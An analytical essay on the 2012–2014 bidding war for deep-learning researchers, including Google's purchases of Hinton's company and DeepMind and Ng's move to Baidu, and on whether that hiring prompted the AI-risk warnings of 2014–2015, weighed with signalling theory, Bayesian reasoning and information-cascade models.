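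Other outlets wrongly reported that Baidu had hired Ng away from Google, which he had already left. Sterling wrote in *Baidu Hires Andrew Ng, Google's Lead "Brain"* that Baidu had "stolen away the head" of Google's deep-learning project. Softpedia reported that Google had lost an important member of its team. Davis (2014) wrote in China Daily that Baidu had hired away Google's top scientist in the field, although the article's headline, *Baidu gets ex-Google scientist Ng in race for AI research*, called him "ex-Google". VentureBeat made the same mistake two months later. The mistake was easy to make, because in January MIT Technology Review had listed Ng among the academics Google had lured into full-time or part-time work, without mentioning that he had left.

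The mistake made the race look fiercer than it was. An academic leaving an education company to return to research was a minor story, but a Chinese search company hiring away the head of its American rival's most famous AI project sounded like part of a struggle between great powers. Fortune (2014) had already written of "a new arms race in the Internet industry" that February, and *Get smart* (2014), another Mercury News article, opened with the same metaphor ten days before Baidu's announcement, although it was mostly about digital assistants and search.

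Sterling went further than the others and compared the goal of software that learns without human help to the "singularity", the moment when machines overtake people. He thought it would be awesome and frightening, and that Ng and his colleagues around the world were racing to get there. The boldest version of the claim depends on an inference close to this one, which rests partly on an error about who employed Ng. But Sterling was writing for Search Engine Land, a site about search marketing, and the founders and investors who mattered most in 2014 could have asked someone who knew Ng.

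The appointment did make researchers notice Baidu. At a party the company gave for a machine-learning conference in Beijing in June 2014, some guests told MIT Technology Review that they had started paying close attention to it only when Ng joined. He stayed for less than three years, and Axios' *AI expert Andrew Ng steps down from China's Baidu* (2017) reported his departure in March 2017.

### How many experts there were

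The best-known estimate of the number of deep-learning experts came from Bengio, who told MIT Technology Review in January 2014 that the world had only about 50, many of them still graduate students. He said about a dozen worked at DeepMind. If he was right, Google gained roughly a quarter of the world's deep-learning experts when it bought the company.

But Bengio did not define "expert", and in the same week Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, gave a figure for Microsoft alone that exceeded Bengio's total for the whole world. Lee told Bloomberg Businessweek, in *The Race to Buy the Human Brains Behind Deep Learning Machines* (2014), that Microsoft had gone from four full-time deep-learning experts to 70 in three years and would have hired more if it could have found them. Bengio was probably counting people who could lead new research, and Lee anyone who worked on deep learning full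 time. Lee's 70 may also include existing employees who had switched from older methods, so some of the growth may have been retraining rather than recruitment.

In December 2013 Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, gave an even vaguer figure for Google's share of the leading experts: "less than 50 percent but certainly more than 5 percent". The top of that range is ten times the bottom, so he seems to have been politely declining to answer rather than giving an estimate. He was also talking about all of machine learning, a much larger field than deep learning. MIT Technology Review, which published the remark, made this clear, but the article's headline was about whether Google was cornering the market on deep learning.

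Companies were bidding for people who could do deep-learning work at once, but each new class of PhDs would ease the shortage a little. Bengio planned to go from four graduate students to 15 in 2014, with industry grants helping to pay for them.

### What they cost

Lee also supplied the comparison that people repeated most. He told Businessweek that in 2013 a top, world-class deep-learning expert cost about as much as a top NFL quarterback prospect. He gave no amount, and "cost" could mean salary alone or include a signing bonus, shares or part of the price of a start-up. MIT Technology Review's paraphrase made a stronger claim about a larger group, that deep-learning experts in general commanded the same seven-figure salaries as some first-year quarterbacks. In 2016, The Economist's *Million-dollar babies* compared the pay of leading AI academics with that of professional athletes.

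Lee knew what Microsoft was paying, so his remark carries some weight, but he was an employer complaining to a business magazine about the price of labour. Bengio, who was on the other side of the market, partly supports his account. He explained his decision to stay in Montreal by saying that he did not think "earning 10 times more" would make him happier, and ten times a professor's salary could easily be a seven-figure sum. The premium was smaller for less famous people. Welling mentioned that his students were getting jobs that paid more than his own.

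Purchases of whole companies give much higher figures per person. Google paid $44 million for Hinton and his two students, or almost $15 million each. If DeepMind had a dozen deep-learning experts, the $400 million reported at the time comes to about $33 million per expert, and the later figure of $650 million to about $54 million. These sums can't be read as salaries, because they went to shareholders, including investors who did no research, and the DeepMind purchase also brought Google several dozen other employees and the company's software. Even so, MIT Technology Review opened its article by asking how much a dozen deep-learning researchers were worth and answering that it was apparently more than $400 million.

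The companies offered more than pay. Norvig thought Google attracted people with its computers and the size of its teams, and told MIT Technology Review that if a researcher wanted a copy of the web, "we just happen to have one sitting around." Ng said he preferred industry for its computing power and large data sets. Researchers who moved for these resources might have done so for less money, so their salaries would understate how attractive the jobs were. For an outsider judging the future of AI, the computers may have mattered more than the pay, because they would let the same people train much larger networks.

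### Figures for the whole industry

In April 2016, The Economist reported, citing data from the firm Quid, that technology giants had spent about $8.5 billion on AI deals in 2015, four times more than in 2010. It later corrected the article to say that the sum did not include research or hiring. The figures cover all of AI and only two years, so they do not show how much of the growth came during the race.

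Data on start-ups show the timing better. According to the research firm CB Insights, whose figures Fortune published in 2016, investors funded 21 AI start-ups in the second quarter of 2011 and 121 in the same quarter of 2016. They invested more than $7.5 billion over those five years, including more than $6 billion after the start of 2014. Most of the money therefore arrived during or after the first famous warnings, so it could have sustained concern about AI risk but is less likely to have started it. Investors also had a good reason to call a start-up an AI company once AI was fashionable, which would inflate the later counts.

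The Economist found no reliable statistics on how many academics were joining technology companies, so it used the share of deep-learning papers whose authors had some corporate affiliation. That share had risen sharply, but it exaggerates the loss to universities. LeCun kept his chair when he joined Facebook, so his papers could count as corporate although he was still teaching and supervising students. Hinton also divided his time between Google and Toronto. The share would also rise if a company let its existing researchers publish more.

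The clearest case of a company hiring away much of a university laboratory's staff came in 2015, after the period covered here, when Uber hired 40 of the 140 staff of a robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon University whose research it had earlier promised to fund. At the end of 2016, Lewis-Kraus reported that starting salaries of seven figures were "not unheard-of" and that Zuckerberg was personally courting graduate students by telephone and video. The hiring race was easy to document by then, but when Hawking and Musk first spoke out in 2014, the evidence of its intensity was limited to the price of DeepMind, a few well-known names and some quotable guesses.

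### What the companies said they wanted

Neither Facebook nor Baidu mentioned AGI or any danger from AI when it announced its new laboratory. Baidu's announcement listed image search, speech recognition, translation and matching advertisements to users. Facebook spoke of the news feed, photos and answering people's questions. It said less about advertising, a use that the Mercury News noted neither Facebook nor Google tended to highlight. Ng, however, told China Daily that deep learning was already creating substantial economic value, and gave better advertisements as one example.

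LeCun came closest to describing a larger ambition. He told his university that he wanted to create intelligent machines and to understand human intelligence, and that Facebook and Google wanted "really intelligent machines" to help their users. Such a machine might act as a "digital best friend" that knew a person's interests and stood between them and the rest of the internet. But he was sure that machines as intelligent as people were far away. He said AI researchers had repeatedly thought they had the answer, only to find that they were driving in fog towards a brick wall. He also remarked that a robot learning for itself would need some built-in signal that hurting people was bad, but he treated this as part of the design and did not suggest that anyone should be alarmed.

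These statements are weak evidence of what executives privately believed. A company that expected to build AGI would have had good reason not to tell its competitors, and one that feared AGI would probably not have said so in a press release. The statements are much better evidence of what outsiders could have learned from the hiring. A donor who followed Facebook and Baidu closely would have concluded that deep learning worked and that serious companies were paying for it, but would have needed an argument from somewhere else to conclude that it might be catastrophic. That fits the more modest version of the claim, that the race made people readier to accept arguments about AI risk that came from other sources.

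Bengio and Ng both played down fears about powerful AI. When MIT Technology Review asked what the first owner of a true AI would do with its power, Bengio replied that there was no need to worry, because companies wanted machine learning for particular tasks and were still far from AI. *Baidu's chief scientist explains why computers won't take over the world* (Harris, 2015) quotes Ng, who held that post in September 2015, calling talk of evil killer robots and superintelligence overblown. Ng argued that almost all the economic value of AI came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples to produce an output from an input, such as judging whether an email is spam. People also learn in many other ways, he argued, and nobody had yet worked out how to make a machine do the same.

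Ng's argument was a fair description of the products of 2015, but it was less reassuring about the research. He had told China Daily in June 2014 that the Sunnyvale laboratory would concentrate on learning without labels, which he considered closer to how people and animals learn and therefore more likely to lead to large breakthroughs.

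## What heavy spending on researchers can prove about future AI

In the week of the DeepMind purchase, some people treated the price as evidence of how far AI would go. On 29 January 2014, for example, MIT Technology Review moved from Google's spending to a question about the first owner of a true AI, though it admitted that this might sound "like a movie plot". That week, a contributor to the forum LessWrong started a thread called *Google may be trying to take over the world* (2014). He was struck that Google was "buying up real experts" as well as people who merely predicted AI, and he asked whether anyone had politely talked to the company about how to avoid accidentally killing everyone.

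Bengio rejected the argument in the same article, where he called the companies' projects "on the way towards AI, but still far from it". He thought Google had bought DeepMind mainly because so many deep-learning experts worked there.

Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. Companies are paying extraordinary sums for a few researchers.
2. They would do so only if they expected an extraordinary return.
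3. So large a return could come only from transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution.
4. The companies know more about the technology than outsiders do.
5. Outsiders should therefore think transformative AI more likely than before, and pay more attention to claims about it, including warnings.

Most of the dispute, including Bengio's reply, is about the step from a large return to transformative AI. But the last step is also weak, because a high price does not show that a technology is dangerous. Facebook offered DeepMind's founders more than Google did and refused the safeguards they wanted. Machine Heart's *Zuckerberg's Two Mistakes That Let Google Snag DeepMind*, which retells Mallaby's history of the company, attributes Facebook's failure to get the deal partly to Zuckerberg's lack of enthusiasm for AI safety. So a buyer who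 cared little about the danger was willing to pay the founders at least as much as one who accepted their conditions.

### When spending is evidence of belief

Economists call an act a costly signal if it reveals what someone knows or believes because it would be too expensive for anyone without that knowledge or belief. Spence introduced the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), where he asked what an employer can learn from a job applicant's education.

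In his example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2, and the employer can't tell them apart before hiring. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but an amount y of it costs a weaker worker y and a better worker only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some level y* and 1 to everybody else, so reaching y* raises a worker's pay by 1. That raise isn't worth the cost to weaker workers if y* is more than 1, but it is to better workers if y* is less than 2. Any level between 1 and 2 therefore lets the employer tell the two groups apart by their education.

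The example works only because education costs the weaker workers more. If it cost everyone the same, Spence points out, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. This is a problem for anyone trying to read Google's mind from what it paid. A purchase at $650 million costs $650 million whether the buyer expects AGI or slightly better search results. It is evidence that the buyer expected transformative AI only if

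$$V_{\text{ordinary}} < \text{price} \le V_{\text{ordinary}} + V_{\text{transformative}}$$

where the first V is what the researchers would be worth for ordinary products and the second is the extra value the buyer hopes to get from transformative AI. If the ordinary value alone covers the price, a company with no interest in AGI would have paid it too.

A signal also has to be visible to outsiders. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), which explained the Nobel prize that Spence shared, describes signals as "observable and costly actions". Google's $44 million purchase of Hinton's company was costly, but in 2013 almost nobody outside the auction could see the price.

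Google wouldn't disclose what it paid for DeepMind either. This slightly strengthens the argument from spending, since a company that hides a price is probably not paying it for show. The spending can also be a signal even though Google had no wish to send one, just as the workers in Spence's model need not think of themselves as signalling when they go to college.

### How small a gain would repay Google

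Google (2014) reported revenue of $59.8 billion for 2013, including $50.6 billion from advertising. Its total revenue averaged $44 million about every six and a half hours.

The table below shows how much Google's advertising revenue would have had to rise permanently to repay each purchase. It assumes that Google wanted a return of 10% a year. It also assumes that Google kept 76 cents of each extra advertising dollar, because it paid 24% of its advertising revenue to partners in the last quarter of 2013.

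| Purchase | Price per person | Google revenue equal to the price | Rise in advertising revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton and two students, $44 million | $14.7 million | 6.4 hours | 0.01% |
| DeepMind at $400 million, counting a dozen specialists | $33 million | 2.4 days | 0.10% |
| DeepMind at $650 million, counting a staff of 50 | $13 million | 4 days | 0.17% |

The staff of 50 is Bengio's estimate. The Information reported 75 employees, which would lower DeepMind's price to under $9 million each. Counting all staff, Google paid no more per person for DeepMind than for Hinton's company. The total was almost 15 times higher because DeepMind was a much bigger group, so the two deals are poor evidence that researchers became more expensive during 2013.

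The researchers also needed salaries and computers. If DeepMind cost another $100 million a year to run, Google's advertising revenue, which grew by 16% in 2013, would have had to rise by about 0.4% to cover everything.

Google had good reason to expect gains of this size from deep learning. Google Brain, which Ng had started, worked at first with a few product groups. According to High Scalability's *Jeff Dean on Large-Scale Deep Learning at Google*, other teams came for help as they heard that it had solved problems for their colleagues. Scientific American's *Springtime for AI* dates the first speech products based on deep learning to 2012. A spokesperson told Fortune that Google had gone from two deep-learning projects in 2012 to more than 1,000 in 2016. Small improvements to many products could easily have paid for Hinton's group.

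Google's purchase of DeepMind is harder to explain by advertising revenue. DeepMind had no product, and its best-known program played video games, so a buyer who only wanted more clicks on advertisements could have found a more obvious company. This purchase is the most plausible case for treating heavy spending as evidence about future AI. The arithmetic shows that an ordinary motive would have been enough, but it can't rule out others.

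But even if Google was paying for a chance at AGI, it may have thought the chance was tiny. If transformative AI would be worth a trillion dollars to its owner, a buyer could justify spending $650 million to raise its chance of being that owner by about 1 in 1,500. Nobody could tell from the price alone whether Google's executives expected AGI soon or thought it was unlikely but worth four days' revenue.

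Google could also be wrong, and its purchase of the phone maker Motorola Mobility did not prove that it knew the future of phones. It bought Motorola in 2012, a year in which it spent $10.6 billion on acquisitions, about 16 times the later figure for DeepMind. Motorola made an operating loss of $384 million in the last quarter of 2013, and Google agreed to sell it in the same week that the DeepMind deal became public.

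### Scarce people, rivals and auctions

The shortage of deep-learning researchers is enough to explain why each of them was expensive, without any assumption about what they would eventually build. In *What is going on with DeepMind and Google?*, Braun wrote that his first reaction to DeepMind's rumoured price of $500 million was "What The F...", but that on reflection he thought it was probably justified. He guessed that the number of people in the world who had mastered the technology was in the low hundreds, and that Google might have secured 50 of them at once. His estimate of the total is several times Bengio's, but both men thought that DeepMind employed a substantial share of the experts.

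Google may also have wanted to keep DeepMind's researchers away from Facebook. DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu had helped write Torch7, a machine-learning library. His two co-authors had close ties to LeCun, who had just joined Facebook. Braun and some colleagues asked, half seriously, whether Google had bought DeepMind partly so that Facebook wouldn't get the whole Torch team. The Christian Science Monitor repeated a report that DeepMind had been hiring staff away from both Google and Facebook. Buying DeepMind would have ended Google's losses.

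This motive can lead companies to pay very high prices. If a rival with better researchers could have taken 1% of Google's advertising revenue, Google would have lost about $500 million a year. Two companies that each fear such a loss can bid far more for researchers than those researchers would add to the industry's total profits, even if neither company expects anything transformative.

The winner may also have simply paid too much. When several companies estimate the value of the same thing, some will probably guess too high, and one of those is likely to win. Economists call this the winner's curse. In the Lake Tahoe auction, two companies would have had to make that mistake, because Baidu and Google were both still bidding when Hinton stopped at $44 million, so the explanation is weaker there. In DeepMind's case, Braun thought that the founders were good at selling their idea and that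 the "arms race" in deep learning had helped them get a fabulous price.

### How far a reader should have moved

These alternatives weaken the inference but don't make it worthless. How much a bidding war should change someone's mind depends on how surprising the bidding would be if transformative AI were not on the way.

Before hearing of the purchases, a reader might give a 10% chance to transformative AI within a few decades. She thinks a bidding war like this one is 90% likely if transformative AI is coming, and still 60% likely if it isn't, for the commercial reasons above. Out of 1,000 imaginary worlds that fit her views, 100 have transformative AI on the way, and 90 of those have a bidding war. Of the other 900 worlds, 540 have one. Transformative AI is therefore coming in 90 of the 630 worlds with a bidding war, so seeing the war raises her estimate from 10% to about 14%.

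Now suppose that she thinks companies would almost never behave like this for ordinary reasons, and lowers the 60% to 10%. The 900 worlds now produce only 90 wars, so half of all the worlds with a war have transformative AI on the way, and her estimate jumps to 50%. The general rule, known as Bayes' theorem, is

$$P(T \mid W) = \frac{P(W \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(W \mid T)\,P(T) + P(W \mid \text{not } T)\,P(\text{not } T)}$$

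where T means that transformative AI is coming and W that a bidding war happens. The next table gives the result for readers who start from different estimates, all of whom expect a war with probability 0.9 if T is true.

| Estimate before the war | After, if a war for commercial reasons alone has probability 0.6 | If 0.3 | If 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.9% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 14% | 25% | 50% |
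| 30% | 39% | 56% | 79% |

People who agreed about everything else could therefore have drawn very different conclusions from the same purchases. The argument in the MIT Technology Review sentence holds only if a hiring war for commercial reasons was unlikely, and Bengio and Braun both wrote or spoke as if it was likely. The price arithmetic supports them, since deep learning already worked and the companies were rich and could easily have earned the money back. Even 0.6 may be too low an estimate of that probability. At 0.9, the war would be equally likely either way, so it shouldn't change anyone's mind.

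The other probability in the example, 0.9, is also arguably too high, because transformative AI might arrive in 2045 without a fight over researchers in 2012.

Treating the hiring as separate evidence from the technical progress also risks counting the same evidence twice. Someone who understood the ImageNet result of 2012 could have predicted that companies would compete for the people behind it. She should have changed her mind when she saw the result, and would then have learned little more from the auctions. A physicist or donor who couldn't judge a paper on image recognition could get a rough idea from the price of what specialists thought of it. The purchases could therefore reasonably have influenced outsiders more than researchers. But the outsiders were partly learning, second-hand, that the technology had improved, so it is hard to say whether the hiring or the technical progress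 persuaded them.

The table also suggests that the change in probability alone probably could not have turned sceptics into believers. A reader who started at 10% already had good reason to pay attention to a possible catastrophe, and one who started at 1% would have ended below 2% if she thought the commercial motives were strong. If the race made many such people suddenly take AI risk seriously, it more likely did so by making the subject respectable, as one would expect from the argument about silly-looking claims on the Practical Ethics blog.

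### Whether the bidders copied one another

Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Facebook all wanted deep-learning researchers, but they do not count as four separate expert opinions if some of them only copied the others.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, uses an example of two restaurants to show how badly copying can go wrong. Everyone initially thinks there is a 51% chance that restaurant A is better than restaurant B. Each of 100 people also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the person with the only tip for A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers the first person's tip from this choice. It cancels her own tip for B, so she falls back on the 51% and also goes to A. The third person learns nothing from the second person's choice, since she would have gone to A whatever her tip, so he faces the same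 decision she did and goes to A too. All 100 people end up in A, although together they had overwhelming evidence for B.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, gave information cascades their name. Their simplest model has people deciding one after another whether to adopt something, each with a private clue that is right with probability p. Once the first two people have made the same choice, the third should copy them even if her clue points the other way, and so should everybody after her. In a long line, the probability that the crowd settles on the right choice is

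$$\frac{p(p+1)}{2(1-p+p^2)}$$

If each person's clue is right 70% of the time and people see only one another's choices, the crowd is right about 75% of the time. A hundred people who all agree are therefore only slightly more reliable than the first person alone. If a hundred people could also see one another's clues, they would almost never be wrong.

The bidders at Lake Tahoe fit this model badly. Hinton hid their identities from one another, so a company could see that another bidder was willing to pay more but not whether that bidder was worth copying. Three of the four also had their own evidence. *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a blog post written by a Google employee months before the auction, describes a project that spread a deep network over 16,000 processor cores and went well beyond earlier results just by using more computation. Baidu was already using deep learning in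 voice search, and Microsoft had spent years building its own group of experts. Their evidence overlapped, since all of them had also seen the ImageNet result, but they were not blindly following Google.

Facebook looks more like a follower, because it set up its AI team six months after Google's purchase of Hinton's company became public. But it also asked LeCun and Bengio for advice, and it had reportedly courted DeepMind in 2012.

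Companies can also copy one another without learning anything. Banerjee discusses an explanation by the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, in which managers imitate others to persuade their superiors that they are right. An executive who ignored deep learning while every rival invested in it would look foolish if it succeeded, but would look less foolish for overpaying if everyone else had overpaid too. A reader of Braun's post similarly predicted that Facebook, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon would suffer from "FOMO", the fear of missing out.

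The companies' independent information was about speech, images and advertisements. It was good evidence that deep learning would be useful but poor evidence about transformative AI, on which they may have had no private information. Even if no company had copied another, an outsider who treated four companies' interest in deep learning's usefulness as four separate pieces of evidence for transformative AI would have been overcounting.

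### What the bidders knew

Braun was well placed to judge whether DeepMind had something special because he knew the work of several of its researchers. Within days of the purchase, he wrote that the company's Pong demonstration at the NIPS workshop was technically impressive but close to the published state of the art. Martin Riedmiller, one of the researchers behind it, had given a talk in 2010 about controlling toy racing cars using only a video feed of the track. Braun accepted the price but disagreed with what others concluded from it. He thought it was "a long shot" to claim that DeepMind was nearer to "solving AI" than the rest of the field, and he didn't think the field itself was anywhere close.

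He was judging what DeepMind had shown in public, however, and the best defence of the inference is that the buyers had seen more. Google knew the results of its own unpublished experiments, and Page had watched DeepMind's Atari program, perhaps long before the paper came out. Outsiders could reasonably have suspected that buyers with this access were paying for something not yet public. But DeepMind had published the Atari result by the time of the purchase, so specialists like Braun could assess it too. If Google bought DeepMind because of something more impressive that was still secret, it was not the demonstration that Page is known to have seen.

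Some of the people spending the money did expect general AI. The LessWrong thread quotes Page saying in 2007 that some people at Google were "really trying to build artificial intelligence and to do it on a large scale". Page personally led the purchase of a company founded to build AGI, and that ambition was probably part of the reason. Another participant in the thread doubted that Google had its own AGI team, but thought the work of Ray Kurzweil's group there was probably part of Page's long-term plans.

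This is evidence that one important buyer hoped for an extraordinary return, but much weaker evidence that he was right to. Page made his remark five years before the ImageNet result, so his hope can't have come from anything the bidders learned in 2012 or 2013. He might well have bought DeepMind even if transformative AI were a century away. Outsiders learned from the purchase that he still believed in general AI and would pay to pursue it.

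Google's purchase of DeepMind looks very good now. The consultancy Tag1 writes on its blog that Google's bet paid off in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Fortune (2026) reported that he had told his staff he believed AGI was close. In Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Mallaby said his big surprise was how effectively Google and Hassabis had fought back against OpenAI.

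Someone who became more confident in transformative AI because of the prices in 2014 was therefore more right than Braun about where the field was going, but that doesn't show that the prices were a good reason for confidence. That depends on how often companies would fight over researchers when transformative AI was not on the way, which has to be judged from hiring sprees that led nowhere, not from DeepMind's later success. Braun, who had followed machine learning for about 15 years, remembered two companies that had hired many bright people with the promise of interesting work, WhizBang! Labs in the late 1990s and BIOwulf in the early 2000s. He wrote that such companies had often closed after a few years because their researchers took the promise too seriously and neglected the business.

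## The reasons given in the public warnings of 2014 and 2015

In eleven statements from 2014 and 2015, nobody gave a purchase or a hire as a reason for concern. Five mention the money going into AI, and in one of the others Musk named DeepMind. If the bidding for researchers persuaded famous people that AI was dangerous, we would expect some of them to mention it when they explained why they were worried.

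Russell gave the earliest of these warnings to GiveWell, which evaluates charities, a month after the news that Google had bought DeepMind. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) summarises his main points. In April he, Hawking and two MIT physicists, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, published *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014). Bostrom's book came out in July. Musk and Gates both recommended it, as Khatchadourian recounts in *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), his New Yorker profile of Bostrom.

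In November Musk and Russell each commented on an essay on Edge, a website where scientists and technologists debate. Musk's comment soon disappeared, but a forum post, *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, preserved it. Hawking spoke to the BBC in December. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark had co-founded the year before, published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. A longer research agenda by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) has the same title. In February Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), who ran the Cambridge centre that newspapers had mocked in 2012, tried to explain in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* why the letter had come when it did.

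| Statement | Money going into AI | Technical progress | Other grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell to GiveWell, February 2014 | Billions of dollars for small improvements | Many areas of AI, autonomous systems | Nobody knows how to specify a safe goal |
| Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, April 2014 | "Unprecedented investments" | Self-driving cars, *Jeopardy!*, Siri, Google Now, Cortana | Machines could improve themselves |
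| Bostrom's book, July 2014, as Khatchadourian describes it | – | Programs that win games | An intelligence explosion |
| Musk on Twitter, August 2014 | – | – | Bostrom's book |
| Musk on Edge, November 2014 | – | Very fast progress outside narrow AI | What people close to DeepMind could see |
| Russell on Edge, November 2014 | Billions of dollars a year | Faster research, more optimism among senior researchers | Goals that differ from human values |
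| Hawking to the BBC, December 2014 | – | – | Machines could redesign themselves |
| Open letter, January 2015 | A "virtuous cycle" of profit and research | Speech recognition, image classification, driverless cars and others | – |
| Research agenda, January 2015 | The same "virtuous cycle" | The same list | The chance of success is not negligible |
| Ó hÉigeartaigh, February 2015 | – | Deep learning, robotics | Hawking's opinion |
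| Gates, 2015 | – | – | Bostrom's book |

Russell was involved in all five statements that mention money. He gave the interview, co-wrote the article and the agenda, posted the second Edge comment and signed the letter. The five mentions may therefore be closer to one man's repeated opinion than to five separate opinions.

### The article by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek

The four scientists published their article in the Huffington Post on 19 April 2014, twelve weeks after the DeepMind news, and in The Independent on 1 May. They opened with the new film *Transcendence* and asked readers not to write off highly intelligent machines as science fiction. Both publication dates come from *The Hawking Fallacy Argued, A Personal Opinion*, a blog post about one critic's attempt to dismiss fear of AGI as the "Hawking Fallacy".

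Its second paragraph comes closer to mentioning the talent race than any of the other famous warnings. The scientists wrote that AI research was progressing rapidly and that recent achievements were "merely symptoms of an IT arms race fueled by unprecedented investments". They added that the race was building on increasingly mature theory, and that these achievements would probably look small compared with those of the coming decades.

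Hawking and his colleagues argued that heavy spending would make AI improve faster, whatever the companies knew or believed, whereas some outsiders treated DeepMind's price as evidence of what Google knew. Most of the objections to the outsiders' argument do not apply to Hawking's. Google might have bought DeepMind only to sell more advertising, and might have paid far too much, but the researchers would still have had bigger computers to work with.

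The scientists' examples, however, were self-driving cars, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the digital assistants Apple's Siri, Google Now and Microsoft's Cortana. These don't suggest a link to the race. IBM's *Jeopardy!* win and the launch of Siri both date from 2011, before the ImageNet result, and neither IBM nor Apple bid for Hinton's company. The scientists also didn't mention deep learning, DeepMind or any researcher's new job.

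The scientists may have chosen examples that their readers would recognise. Millions of people had Siri on their phones in April 2014, while very few had heard of DeepMind. Fortune had used the phrase "arms race" for the internet companies' interest in deep learning two months earlier, so the scientists could have had the hiring in mind. But "unprecedented investments" in information technology could equally refer to spending on data centres and phones.

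Most of the article's argument does not depend on investment. The scientists argued that no law of physics prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does. Machines with superhuman intelligence could then keep improving their own design, as Good had realised in 1965. They might outsmart financial markets, manipulate leaders and develop weapons that people couldn't understand. The scientists thought that humanity would presumably prepare if a superior alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades, but that it was doing little to prepare for AI.

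An argument from physics shows that something is possible but not when it might happen, so this one would have been just as valid in 1965. The scientists' reason for acting in 2014 is in the paragraph about rapid progress and the arms race, so that paragraph matters more than its length suggests.

They also wrote that the short-term impact of AI depended on who controlled it, but that "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". Someone whose main fear was that Google would get to AGI first would be unlikely to have written this. At least for these four people, the sentence is evidence against the version of the claim in which the race redirected worry towards one company's power.

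The later version, The Independent's *Stephen Hawking*, is almost a reprint. Ignoring intelligent machines is now potentially the worst mistake "in history" instead of the worst "ever", and a phrase about scientists, industrialists and generals was cut from the final appeal. The sentence about the arms race is the same apart from the spelling of "fuelled", so The Independent's editors did not add it. Not everyone treated that sentence as the important part. Three days after the first version came out, a blogger posted a long extract, titled *We should take Skynet seriously*, that began with the physics and left out the arms race.

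### Who was behind the warnings

The Independent put Hawking's name in its headline, but the article was probably Tegmark's project. Naff wrote in *Cosmic Quest*, an interview with Tegmark published that year, that Tegmark had "recently rallied Stephen Hawking and other luminaries" to give the warning. MIT News called Tegmark a co-author of the article and didn't mention Wilczek, who was also an MIT professor. These accounts don't establish who wrote which sentence.

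Scientific American later went further and reported that Gates, Hawking and Musk had all been responding to an initiative of Tegmark's. That seems too strong in Musk's case, because he was talking about killer machines in June 2014 and recommending Bostrom's book in August. But the people who gave the warnings did know one another. Moss (2014), in a notice for Cambridge's philosophy faculty, noted that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Their article named four institutes that did serious research on the danger, including that centre and Tegmark's own institute.

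Tegmark and Russell, who may have been the main organisers, had both written about machines surpassing human intelligence before the DeepMind deal became public. Tegmark's book *Our Mathematical Universe* came out in January 2014. According to Naff, it covers the danger of stumbling into a world where machines are more intelligent than people, and in the last chapter Tegmark pleads with readers to take threats to human existence seriously. Russell's interest was older. He told GiveWell that he had run a workshop called "The Big Picture" in the late 1990s, which left him with the impression that most people in his field didn't want to think about the long-term effects of major advances. The 2009 edition of his textbook explained the intelligence explosion.

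Google's purchase of DeepMind therefore can't have given either man the basic idea. It could still have made them think the danger was closer, or that newspapers would now print their warnings. Russell told GiveWell that the case for putting off the subject was weaker than it had been five or ten years earlier, because progress had sped up in many parts of AI and the economic incentives were immense. A company or researcher could gain billions of dollars from a small improvement to an algorithm. He also expected a race to improve and deploy powerful AI once it existed, as had happened with nuclear weapons. The summary of the conversation doesn't mention DeepMind, although Google had bought it the month before.

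### The open letter and the research agenda

The open letter came out of a private conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, which Tegmark hosted and Tallinn helped pay for. The guests included AI researchers, lawyers and people who worked on AI risk, groups that did not usually meet. Tegmark told Khatchadourian that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights.

The letter's account of investment is more detailed than the April article's. In that account, AI had begun to move from the laboratory into products that earned money, after which "even small improvements in performance are worth large sums of money". Companies therefore put more into research, which presumably leads to further improvements. Russell had told GiveWell something similar eleven months before. Early in his career, Bostrom had also predicted that demand for AI would build up in medicine,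 finance, entertainment and defence. He told Khatchadourian that improving Amazon's book recommendations by one per cent would be worth a lot, which was clear without any knowledge of the auction at Lake Tahoe.

One sentence in the letter comes almost word for word from the April article. Both texts include the claim that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence", followed by the same remark about magnifying that intelligence with AI. Tegmark is also the letter's contact for questions, so the letter should not count as independent support for the article.

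The tone changed between April and January. The April text described money as fuelling an "arms race" and warned that success in creating AI might be the last event in human history. The January letter described the money as driving a "virtuous cycle", mentioned only "potential pitfalls", and recommended research to make sure that AI systems do what people want.

The letter's language was milder partly because of who signed it. The Cambridge centre's notice, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (CSER, 2015), reported more than 70 signatories by 11 January, including all three founders of DeepMind and several other Google employees. The later list of prominent signatories includes Hinton, Sutskever, LeCun and Bengio. The companies had competed for these people, who would probably not have signed a letter that gave their own hiring as a cause for alarm, so we can infer very little from its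 omission of the purchases.

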